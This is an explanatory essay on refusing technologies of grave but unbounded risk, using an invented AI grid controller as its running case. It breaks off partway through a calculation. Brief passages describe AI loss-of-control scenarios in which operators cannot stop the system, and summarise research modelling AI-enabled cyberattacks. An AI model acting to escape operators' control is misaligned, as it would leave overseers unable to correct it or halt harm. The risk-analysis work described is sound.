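# Precautionary rejection of technologies with high potential impact and highly uncertain risk

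## What it means to refuse a technology as a precaution

Precautionary rejection means refusing or halting a technology without proof that it will cause harm, because the harm could be grave and nobody can bound the risk. It is the most drastic of the policies grouped under the precautionary principle, often summarized as "better safe than sorry". *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces the principle from the first international environmental initiatives of the 1970s, through the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "foresight principle") of German environmental policy in the 1980s, to the treaties of the 1990s.

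Much of the appeal of precaution comes from bad experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the possibility of lung disease because no causal link had been proven, and by the time researchers established one, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. Stirling lists artificial intelligence and autonomous robotics among the fields that now raise the problem, along with synthetic biology, gene editing and climate geoengineering. The problem is acute for AI because people can give one system control over a service that a whole country depends on.

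A government can refuse a technology by stopping its development, its use inside the company that built it, or its release to anyone else, either temporarily or permanently. The simplest version of the argument concerns deployment, meaning the decision to start using a system.

### The argument in premises

1. The technology could do grave harm. Its severity is very high, counting the size, spread, duration and irreversibility of the harm.
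2. Nobody can bound the risk, that is, show that the probability of the harm stays below some tolerable ceiling.
3. No viable fall-back exists, and nobody will fund one.
4. Therefore, do not deploy.

A fallback is a way to keep an essential service running, perhaps less well, when the technology fails or somebody switches it off. It is viable only if it has staff, money and a record of tests, and can take over in the time available.

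The argument is set out this way to make it easy to challenge. Estimating the harm tests premise 1, which fails if the worst credible failure would be expensive but recoverable. Estimating the uncertainty tests premise 2. Because this premise doesn't claim that disaster is likely, a critic can't refute it by saying that disaster probably won't happen, and must instead put an upper limit on its probability. Premise 3 needs two tests. Costing a fall-back addresses the engineering question, and finding out whether anyone will pay for it addresses the budget question. The second test is needed because a country can have an excellent emergency plan but employ no one who has practised it.

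Premise 3 bears on the other two. A fall-back that takes over within the hour reduces the loss from a failure and lets the operators turn the system off as soon as they dislike what they see. Without one, turning the system off is itself a disaster, and a mistaken decision to deploy becomes very hard to undo.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because they are statements of fact and "do not deploy" is an instruction. The argument also needs a decision rule under which refusing is better than deploying whenever the three premises hold. Without that rule, somebody could accept every premise and deploy anyway, arguing that the benefits are large or that refusal has dangers of its own. Critics who call precaution incoherent start from the dangers of refusal. If people would learn enough by waiting to change premise 2, the refusal should be temporary.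 "Do not deploy" also has to become an order to particular people to stop doing particular things.

### An invented case: the electricity grid

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let an AI system run its national electricity grid. AI control would save 400 million euros a year, but a failure would cost 200 billion. The yearly probability of a failure is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can narrow it further.

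If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 2 million euros a year, and the saving is two hundred times as large. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 2 billion euros a year, five times the saving. The break-even probability is the yearly chance of disaster at which expected harm equals benefit. Here it is the saving of 400 million euros divided by the harm of 200 billion, or 1 in 500, which falls within the estimated range. Over thirty years of operation, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.03 per cent at the low end of the range and about 26 per cent at the high end.

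The top of the range is more of a problem than its width. If tests could rule out estimates above 1 in 1,000, the remaining estimates would still differ by a factor of a hundred, but the expected harm would be at most 200 million a year, half the saving. A planner who goes by expected value could then decide without settling the remaining disagreement.

People assessing the same technology can differ a thousandfold in their estimates of its risk. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching summary of the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, describes such a disagreement in the early Space Shuttle programme, which the physicist Richard Feynman brought to light while investigating the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Managers put the risk of catastrophic failure on a mission at about 1 in 100,000 or lower, while engineers and technicians closer to the hardware put it at about 1 in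 100 or 1 in 200. NASA went on to lose two orbiters in 135 flights, so the engineers and technicians were much closer.

### Four ways of not knowing

Premise 2 can be true for different reasons. Stirling separates them by asking whether people can confidently characterise the possible outcomes and whether they can confidently give the probabilities. The answers yield four conditions, illustrated here with examples from the grid.

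| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Settled | Settled | Failure of a transformer type with decades of records |
| Uncertainty | Settled | Not settled | A national blackout that everyone can describe and nobody can date |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Settled | Known rates of deliberate local power cuts, with no agreement on whose loss counts most |
| Ignorance | Not fully known | Not settled | A failure by a mechanism that nobody has thought of |

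Ambiguity differs from the other states because more data may not resolve it. People can dispute what an event means even after it has happened, and Stirling applies the term to past outcomes as well as future ones. Deep uncertainty is the state in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that yields them or the list of possible outcomes, so it covers both uncertainty and ignorance in Stirling's terms. The grid case as stated involves only uncertainty, since it has one kind of disaster with one fixed loss. This makes the planners' problem easier than it would be in practice, because a real controller would also bring disputes over what counts as harm and failures that nobody had listed.

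Stirling argues that conventional risk assessment multiplies magnitude by probability and so treats every problem as if it belonged in the first row. He points to ozone depletion, BSE ("mad cow disease") and hormone-disrupting chemicals. In these cases, the main problem was that the mechanism of harm came as a surprise, so assessors could not have included it in their calculations. These examples show that a serious danger can exist even when the calculated risk is low, but they are less helpful for deciding which technologies to refuse. Every new technology involves some ignorance, and some surprises are pleasant. Stirling himself offers the scheme as an aid to thought, since the four conditions usually occur together.

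A hazard is something capable of doing harm, while risk also depends on who or what is exposed to it and how probable the harm then is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) therefore divides risk assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, characterise the severity of its effects, appraise exposure, and finally characterise the risk. An AI controller with a dangerous flaw is the same hazard in a laboratory simulator as in the national control room, but in the simulator it cannot bring down the grid. People who argue for refusal often establish only the hazard. When data are lacking, the Commission allows assessors to assume the worst case. It warns that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, though doing so gives some assurance against underestimating it.

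### What the official wordings support

A United Nations conference adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992. Stirling notes that more states, including the sceptical United States, have accepted its Principle 15 than any other version of the precautionary principle. When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", Principle 15 bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

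This rule excludes uncertainty as a reason for delay but allows other reasons, including cost. A minister who licensed the grid controller, ordered monitoring and paid for some research would have complied. The rule does not require the minister to act, let alone to refuse the technology.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a stronger text at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, which has no legal force, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established", and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof.

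The burden of proof makes refusal possible because it determines what happens when the evidence is unsettled. The project goes ahead if critics carry the burden and stops if proponents do. Under deep uncertainty the evidence is unsettled by definition, so assigning the burden largely decides the case. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) provides for refusal more directly, stating that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their possible adverse effects.

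However, the Wingspread statement is so strong that, taken literally, it would support refusing nearly everything and would therefore not help in choosing what to refuse. It applies to any threat of harm, whereas Rio applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible" damage. SEHN also explains the burden of proof as a duty on those responsible for an activity to vouch that it is harmless, which nobody can do for a new drug or bridge. Premises 1 and 3 make the argument for precautionary rejection narrower than Wingspread, and more defensible.

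The European Commission's guidance of 2000 falls between the two. Officials may invoke the precautionary principle only after they have identified a possible danger, evaluated the available science as fully as they can, and found that it leaves the risk too uncertain. The measures they choose must be proportional to the level of protection they want, consistent with earlier measures in similar fields, based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to review. These measures are provisional but have no fixed end date. They last as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society. The Commission says a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes "the sole possible response". European law already puts the burden of proof on producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, who must get approval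 before selling them, but the Commission declined to make that a general rule.

The European version supports refusal on conditions, including that officials consider less restrictive measures that achieve equivalent protection. A viable fall-back for the grid might be such a measure, so a ban looks disproportionate if the country has one. The ban is much easier to defend if the country has no fall-back and will not pay for one.

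Stirling would object to the emphasis on bans because he sees precaution as a way to steer innovation, not block it. Technologies develop along branching paths, so holding back one path favours another, as doubts about nuclear power favoured renewables. Precaution can also take the form of stricter standards, licences, monitoring or liability, and he insists that it apply evenly to all options, including doing nothing. He is right that precaution need not mean a ban, but steering requires an acceptable alternative. For the grid, an obvious one is an AI system that advises human controllers without replacing them. Where no alternative exists, or where every alternative shares the same danger, refusing one path comes close to refusing the technology.

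### Perrow and Collingridge

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow had made the availability of alternatives half of the decision about whether to refuse a technology. The book is about systems that will sooner or later have serious accidents however well people run them, which Perrow attributed to two properties. In an interactively complex system, small separate failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, the effects spread faster than the operators can understand them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps ran against valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days before. A relief valve also stuck open, while its indicator light showed only that it had received the signal to close. According to Ohio University, the first four failures took place within thirteen seconds. Backup equipment gives limited protection in such a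 system because the same interactions can disable it.

Perrow then plotted technologies by their catastrophic potential and the cost of their alternatives, and drew lines dividing them into three groups.

- Abandon: high potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives. Perrow put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- Restrict: somewhat less dangerous, or costlier to replace. Examples are some marine transport and DNA research.
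- Tolerate and improve: low danger, or very costly alternatives, or both. Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety belong here.

The chart is especially useful under deep uncertainty because it requires no probabilities. Its weakness is that someone has to judge where each technology belongs. Perrow placed chemical plants in the mildest group, but in December 1984, the year the book came out, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 2,000 people immediately and perhaps 8,000 more later. He also set aside the routine harm of burning fossil fuels because it is diffuse and happens by design, not by accident. Yet if coal replaces the abandoned reactors, that harm should count against the alternative, and leaving it out biases the chart towards abandonment.

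Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, rejects the argument that regulators can make dangerous systems safe enough. He holds that good regulation reduces accidents but cannot rule them out, so we must still ask whether some systems should exist at all. His example is Bhopal's sister plant in West Virginia. American safety inspectors gave it a clean bill of health shortly after the Indian disaster. Nine months later a similar accident there put some 135 people in hospital, and the inspectors then found numerous violations. A single plant cannot establish that regulation fails in general, but it does show that a clean inspection can be a poor basis for the ceiling that premise 2 requires.

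Perrow's alternatives, which a country uses instead of a technology, are easy to confuse with fall-backs, which take over after the technology has failed. The same control room can serve as either. Before the grid decision, human control is the alternative, and it costs 400 million euros a year more than AI control. After the decision, it is a fall-back only if somebody keeps it staffed, funded and tested.

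The second early form of the argument concerns time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, he observed that while a technology is young enough to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and that once those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that politics contributes to the difficulty, because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology and those with an interest in its continued use obstruct control.

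The dilemma gives a reason to refuse a technology early, while refusing is still easy, because it may be impossible later. On its own, this reasoning would also justify refusing technologies that turned out well, since the effects of every new technology are hard to predict. Collingridge recommended trial and error in small steps, with designs flexible enough for people to change course before a mistake grows large, rather than bans on whatever societies cannot predict. That advice suits technologies whose early failures are small. If the grid's first serious failure is the 200-billion-euro one, the advice fits poorly unless the country can start with a single region and keep its human controllers' skills up to date, paying their wages out of the 400 million.

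## Estimating how much harm an AI system could do

The first premise of the argument for refusal is that the technology could do grave harm. In the grid case, the planners express that harm as a single figure, 200 billion euros, which they have to derive before anyone can challenge it. The derivation has five steps.

1. List the pathways by which the system could lead to harm.
2. Break each pathway into a chain of events, from the first fault or decision to the damage.
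3. Attach a range to each link in the chain.
4. Combine the ranges into one for the whole pathway.
5. Report the harm by size, spread, duration and reversibility.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller procedure for AI, which is to estimate the harm that would occur without AI and then how much AI adds. The first estimate is needed because criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, and human operators also cause blackouts.

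### Pathways to harm

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) distinguishes misuse, where someone intends the harm, from accidents. It also includes structural risks, which arise from wider economic and political forces, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. If an AI system controlled a power grid, an attacker who hijacked it would be misusing it. If the system misread its sensors and cut off a healthy region, that would be an accident.

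Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop the system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, graded 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. An example would be a power grid controller that operators could not remove for three weeks. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Separating persistence from severity is sensible, but the group then used economic impact as a proxy for both, which largely undoes the separation.

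A service that many people depend on can also fail without malice or any strange behaviour by the AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, describe how a power cut can bring down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. They add that many applications now run on the same few AI models, so a defect in one model can appear at once in every application that uses it. Ten regional controllers built on one model may therefore protect a country much less than ten separate systems would.

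An estimate of how much harm an AI system could do covers only the ways of causing harm that the estimator has listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so their estimates are probably too low.

### Tools for following a pathway

| Tool | What the analyst does | Good for | Main weakness |
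|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Imagines possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Finding pathways | Gives no probabilities |
| Fault tree | Starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of causes | Finding which safeguards matter most | Needs a list of possible failures |
| Event tree | Starts from one fault and follows the branches forward | Finding how far the damage could spread | Copes badly with feedback |
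| Bow tie diagram | Draws the causes of an event on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls on both | Finding gaps in the controls | Simplifies interactions |
| Delphi study | Asks experts for estimates, shows them each other's answers and asks again | Supplying numbers where records are missing | Experts can share a mistake |
| Risk matrix | Sorts risks into cells by likelihood and severity | Quick comparison | Hides large differences |

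Probabilistic risk assessment adds probabilities to event trees and fault trees. A fault tree joins causes with AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

Suppose a long national blackout requires three failures in the same year: the controller sends destabilising commands (1 in 10), the automatic protection does not contain the disturbance (1 in 100), and crews cannot restart the grid within a day (1 in 100). If the failures are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 100,000, the bottom of the planners' range. If the protection and the restart procedure run on the same faulty software, so that one fails whenever the other does, the probability is 1 in 1,000.

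AI risk models are prone to the same error. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current models assume their parameters are independent and rarely justify the assumption. Checking it is laborious because a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. The classical method also assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. They can do this reasonably well for a reactor, but it is harder for a general-purpose AI model, which has no fixed set of tasks. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees on their own are too simple for catastrophic AI risks.

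*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the method work for AI systems. Assessors work through a fixed list covering a system's capabilities, its knowledge, how it can act on the world and the areas it could affect, instead of starting from the scenarios people already talk about. They trace pathways to harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Because failure records are scarce, they place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, then collect the results in a report card. The list and the two-way tracing make it harder to overlook a pathway, but choosing the bands still depends on judgement.

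Using bands introduces the faults of the risk matrix, which Koessler and Schuett nevertheless strongly recommend for comparing risks and setting priorities. A matrix whose bands are each ten times as wide as the one below would rank an 11 per cent chance of a 1.1-billion-euro loss as worse than a 9 per cent chance of a 9-billion-euro loss. Both losses fall in the band from 1 to 10 billion, but the 11 per cent chance falls in a higher likelihood band. Yet the expected loss from that risk is 121 million euros, compared with 810 million from the other. If the top severity band is "over 1 billion", a 2-billion-euro accident also falls in the same band as the 200-billion-euro blackout. The planners could not place the grid in any one cell, because their range of probabilities spans three bands.

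### A model of AI-enabled cyberattack

AI developers have many test scores but very few records of disasters, so researchers have tried to estimate harm by asking experts what a given score would mean for real attacks. The most detailed published attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it calculates the yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacking groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success and the damage per success.

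The team's worked example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The team assumed that, without AI, 10 skilled groups would each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack. This comes to $102 million a year. The success rate is the product of the probabilities of 11 steps, all of which must succeed. Some of the inputs are uncertain. For the number of attacks per group, the team had three estimates (150, 350 and 400) and chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

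To find out what AI adds, the team used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of benchmark performance, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The nine then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Each attack model required 50 such estimates per person, so the team used human experts for only one of the nine models, the ransomware model. For all nine, they also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

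A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the ranges. It drew a random value from each range and multiplied the values together, repeating this 100,000 times to produce a distribution of outcomes. Each repetition used a single expert's answers for every factor, to preserve any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once. These are the ransomware results from the simulated experts, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

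| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4 to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3 to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m | $0.70m (0.28m to 1.84m) | $0.76m (0.38m to 1.53m) |
| Total harm per year | $102m | $103m (8.8m to 1.75bn) | $196m (30m to 2.9bn) |

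The figures in the column without AI are products of best guesses, not simulation results, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. This may be why AI seems to lower the chance of success. The width of the ranges is more informative. With the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile of yearly harm is 17 times the most likely value and about 200 times the 5th percentile. The human experts expected AI to increase the harm far more than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as much, and their distribution had a heavier tail.

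AI at the October 2025 level raised expected harm in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing. It lowered expected harm in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to a flaw in the method. The language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average.

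Two other simplifications exaggerate the harm: the models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. A third, leaving out entirely new kinds of attack, understates it. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is right for a deployment decision. The exercise is more useful for locating disagreement, since two experts whose estimates of total harm differ tenfold can see which factor they disagree about.

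The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. By July 2026, leading models solved about 93 per cent of Cybench, so it was no longer useful for comparing their cyber capability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as their measure. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

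### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set capability thresholds instead of estimating harm directly. These thresholds describe what a model can do that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. Its "Critical" threshold covers more dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

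Capability thresholds serve as a proxy for the severity of harm, on the assumption that a model with certain abilities could cause grave harm. They are fairly easy to test, but they leave out other factors that affect whether those abilities lead to harm, such as who can use the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm that a model adds and scale it by how freely people can use the model. They start from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take their benchmark for catastrophe from Californian law, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut harmful access to about 1.5 per cent of what an open commercial service allows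 to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, which implies that the open service would add about $67 billion a year. They present the inputs as illustrative, and the comparison with the law is loose because its $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident and theirs to a whole year.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a stated harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from two industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

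The grid controller would fail the aviation test even on the planners' most favourable estimate of one failure in 100,000 years. Because the controller runs all year, the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours equals one in about 114,000 years. That limit also concerns the loss of a single aircraft, so a national blackout arguably calls for a stricter one. If the country adopted the upper British figure as its limit on disasters, the controller would pass only if someone could rule out every estimate above 1 in 10,000.

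For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to specify which harm the limit covers and over what period, and produce an estimate precise enough to compare with it. The ransomware estimate spans a factor of 200 for one type of attack, so a limit could easily fall within that range. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also raise the objection that risk thresholds create an incentive to produce low estimates. The Space Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, for example, was far lower than the engineers' estimate.

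### Why severity resists averaging

Calculating expected harm requires an average severity, but for some kinds of disaster the average is nearly useless. Suppose that every blackout on the grid lasts at least a day and that its length follows a Pareto distribution, which is often used for quantities with a few enormous values. The chance that a blackout lasts longer than *x* days is then *x* to the power of minus *a*, where a larger exponent *a* makes long blackouts rarer. The mean length is *a* / (*a* − 1) days if *a* is above 1, and infinite if *a* is 1 or less.

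| Exponent | Median length | Chance of more than 20 days | Mean length | Share of the mean from blackouts over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 days | 0.25% | 2 days | 5% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 days | 3.7% | 11 days | 74% |
| 1 | 2 days | 5% | Unbounded | Not defined |

The typical blackout is nearly the same in all three rows, so a country with a dozen blackouts on record could hardly tell which row applies to it. But with an exponent of 1.1, about three-quarters of the mean comes from the one blackout in 27 that lasts longer than 20 days. Until the country has had one of those, the average of its past blackouts will usually be far below the true mean.

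Because a century-long blackout seems unrealistic, the planners could cut off every blackout at one year. The mean would then fall to 5.5 days for an exponent of 1.1 and 6.9 days for an exponent of 1. But these means depend on the cut-off, which the planners can't determine from records of past blackouts.

A better way to report such a harm is to give the chance that it exceeds each of several levels. Murray and colleagues think that damage per cyberattack probably has a heavy tail, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer these probabilities to an expected loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, used a similar method, asking 272 experts how likely each risk was to reach each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in the next five years. The study covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, infrastructure, privacy and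 democratic norms, and several of the ten have no obvious price.

### The grid's 200 billion euros

The planners assume one severe scenario, a 20-day blackout that costs 10 billion euros a day, or 200 billion in total. Under the Pareto law, the mean blackout would last 20 days only if the exponent were about 1.05.

The choice changes the decision. If the exponent is 2, the mean blackout costs 20 billion euros and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. Every estimate in the planners' range is below that, so a planner who goes by expected value would deploy. If the exponent is 1.1, the mean blackout costs 110 billion euros and the break-even probability is 1 in 275. That lies inside the range, so the decision depends on which estimate the planner uses. If the exponent is 1 and there is no cut-off, the expected harm exceeds the saving at any probability above zero.

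Reported in full, the harm is 200 billion euros in size, national in spread and 20 days in duration, and only partly reversible, since the power comes back but the dead do not. The single figure also leaves out a good deal:

- **Deaths and injuries.** Hospitals, heating and water treatment need electricity, and the planners have put no price on lives.
- **Rising daily costs.** Fuel, food and batteries run out, so the fifteenth day would probably cost more than the first. Failed communications could also slow the restart.
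- **Other countries.** A disturbance can cross into connected grids.
- **Lasting damage.** Crews may need months to replace ruined equipment, and some firms would never reopen.
- **Deliberate attack.** An attacker could choose the coldest week of the year.
- **Smaller failures.** Ordinary regional blackouts would add to the total.
- **Blackouts under human control.** The planners should subtract the harm that human operators would have caused anyway.

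The first six omissions make the estimate too low, and the last makes it too high. The controller probably falls under premise 1 despite these omissions, because a loss of 200 billion euros is about 200 times the Californian benchmark for a catastrophe.

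## Estimating how uncertain that risk is

A loss of 200 billion euros satisfies premise 1. The planners support premise 2, that nobody can bound the risk, with their range of yearly probabilities, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A minister given this range needs to know what it means and whether more work would narrow it.

### What a range means and what could narrow it

A probability interval contains every value that the evidence does not exclude. Those values need not be equally likely, and the true one may not be near the middle. Planners who want a single number have to assume how likely each value is, and their decision can depend on that assumption. If every probability in the grid's range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200 and the expected harm is 1 billion euros a year, well above the saving of 400 million. If each tenfold band is equally likely (1 in 100,000 to 1 in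 10,000, and so on), the average is about 1 in 690 and the expected harm is about 290 million, less than the saving. Nothing known about the grid favours either assumption, so the planners should report the interval beside any average they calculate.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Research can reduce only the epistemic kind. Even if the planners knew that the yearly risk was exactly 1 in 500, they could not say which year the failure would happen. To tell the two apart, they can ask what observation would narrow the range of their risk estimate, and when they could expect to have it.

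| Doubt about the grid | What would reduce it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the automatic protection and the restart procedure share software? | Inspecting the code | Weeks |
| Does the controller behave in a crisis as it does in tests? | Real crises | Perhaps decades |
| Has everyone missed a way for it to fail? | No particular study | Unknown |
| In which year will a failure come? | Nothing | Never |

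Inspecting the code is well worth the few weeks it would take. Shared software made the blackout in the earlier calculation a hundred times more likely, so the inspection could settle a hundredfold disagreement about the risk. Uncertainty about behaviour in a crisis is also epistemic, but it is unlikely to be reduced in time for a minister who must decide this year.

### Scoring experts against known answers

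When records are missing, planners ask experts, some of whom are far too sure of themselves. Structured expert judgement is meant to identify them. In the best-known version, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, the organisers mix the questions they care about with "seed" questions whose answers only they know. Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity. The organisers score the experts on calibration (whether the true values fall between their percentiles as often as they should) and on informativeness (how narrow their ranges are), and give more weight to those who do well on both.

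Suppose an engineer gives 90 per cent ranges for the durations of ten past blackouts, and only four of the ranges contain the true duration. A well-calibrated person would get four or fewer right about once in 7,000 attempts. The planners can reasonably give that engineer's estimate for the AI controller little or no weight.

The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real one. An expert who knows how long past blackouts lasted has shown good judgement about ordinary blackouts, but not about an AI system that nobody has yet put in charge of a grid.

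### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. The two groups' forecasts converged little over the course of the tournament.

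In 2025 the Institute scored the forecasts that could by then be checked, and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. The Institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their forecasts of extinction, so the scores give no reason to trust one long-range forecast over another. The 2022 figures should now be treated as historical, because the people who gave them expected slower AI progress than occurred.

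Wording also changes the answers. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent among researchers who were asked more narrowly about the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of these numbers reflect the wording more than a settled belief.

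Individual forecasts published since then are higher, but they come from people who chose to speak rather than from a sample. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments 10 per cent within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the figure is more than 50 per cent, with no date attached.

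The spread between groups' estimates is a better measure of ignorance than the width of any one person's range. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. At the end, the median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 per cent among the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, a more than hundredfold difference.

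Whether research could close that gap depends on what people disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and causes, but rarely over current facts or whether extinction would be bad. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding fits the Institute's experience. Some of the disagreement may also come from people not having met each other's arguments, and that part would be easy to reduce. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 per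 cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources.

### When the safety case is wrong

A developer who wants to deploy a technology will usually present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low. Suppose the grid controller's developer gives a yearly probability of disaster of 1 in 100,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. A minister needs an estimate that also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

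Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or unsound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the case has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100. This gives

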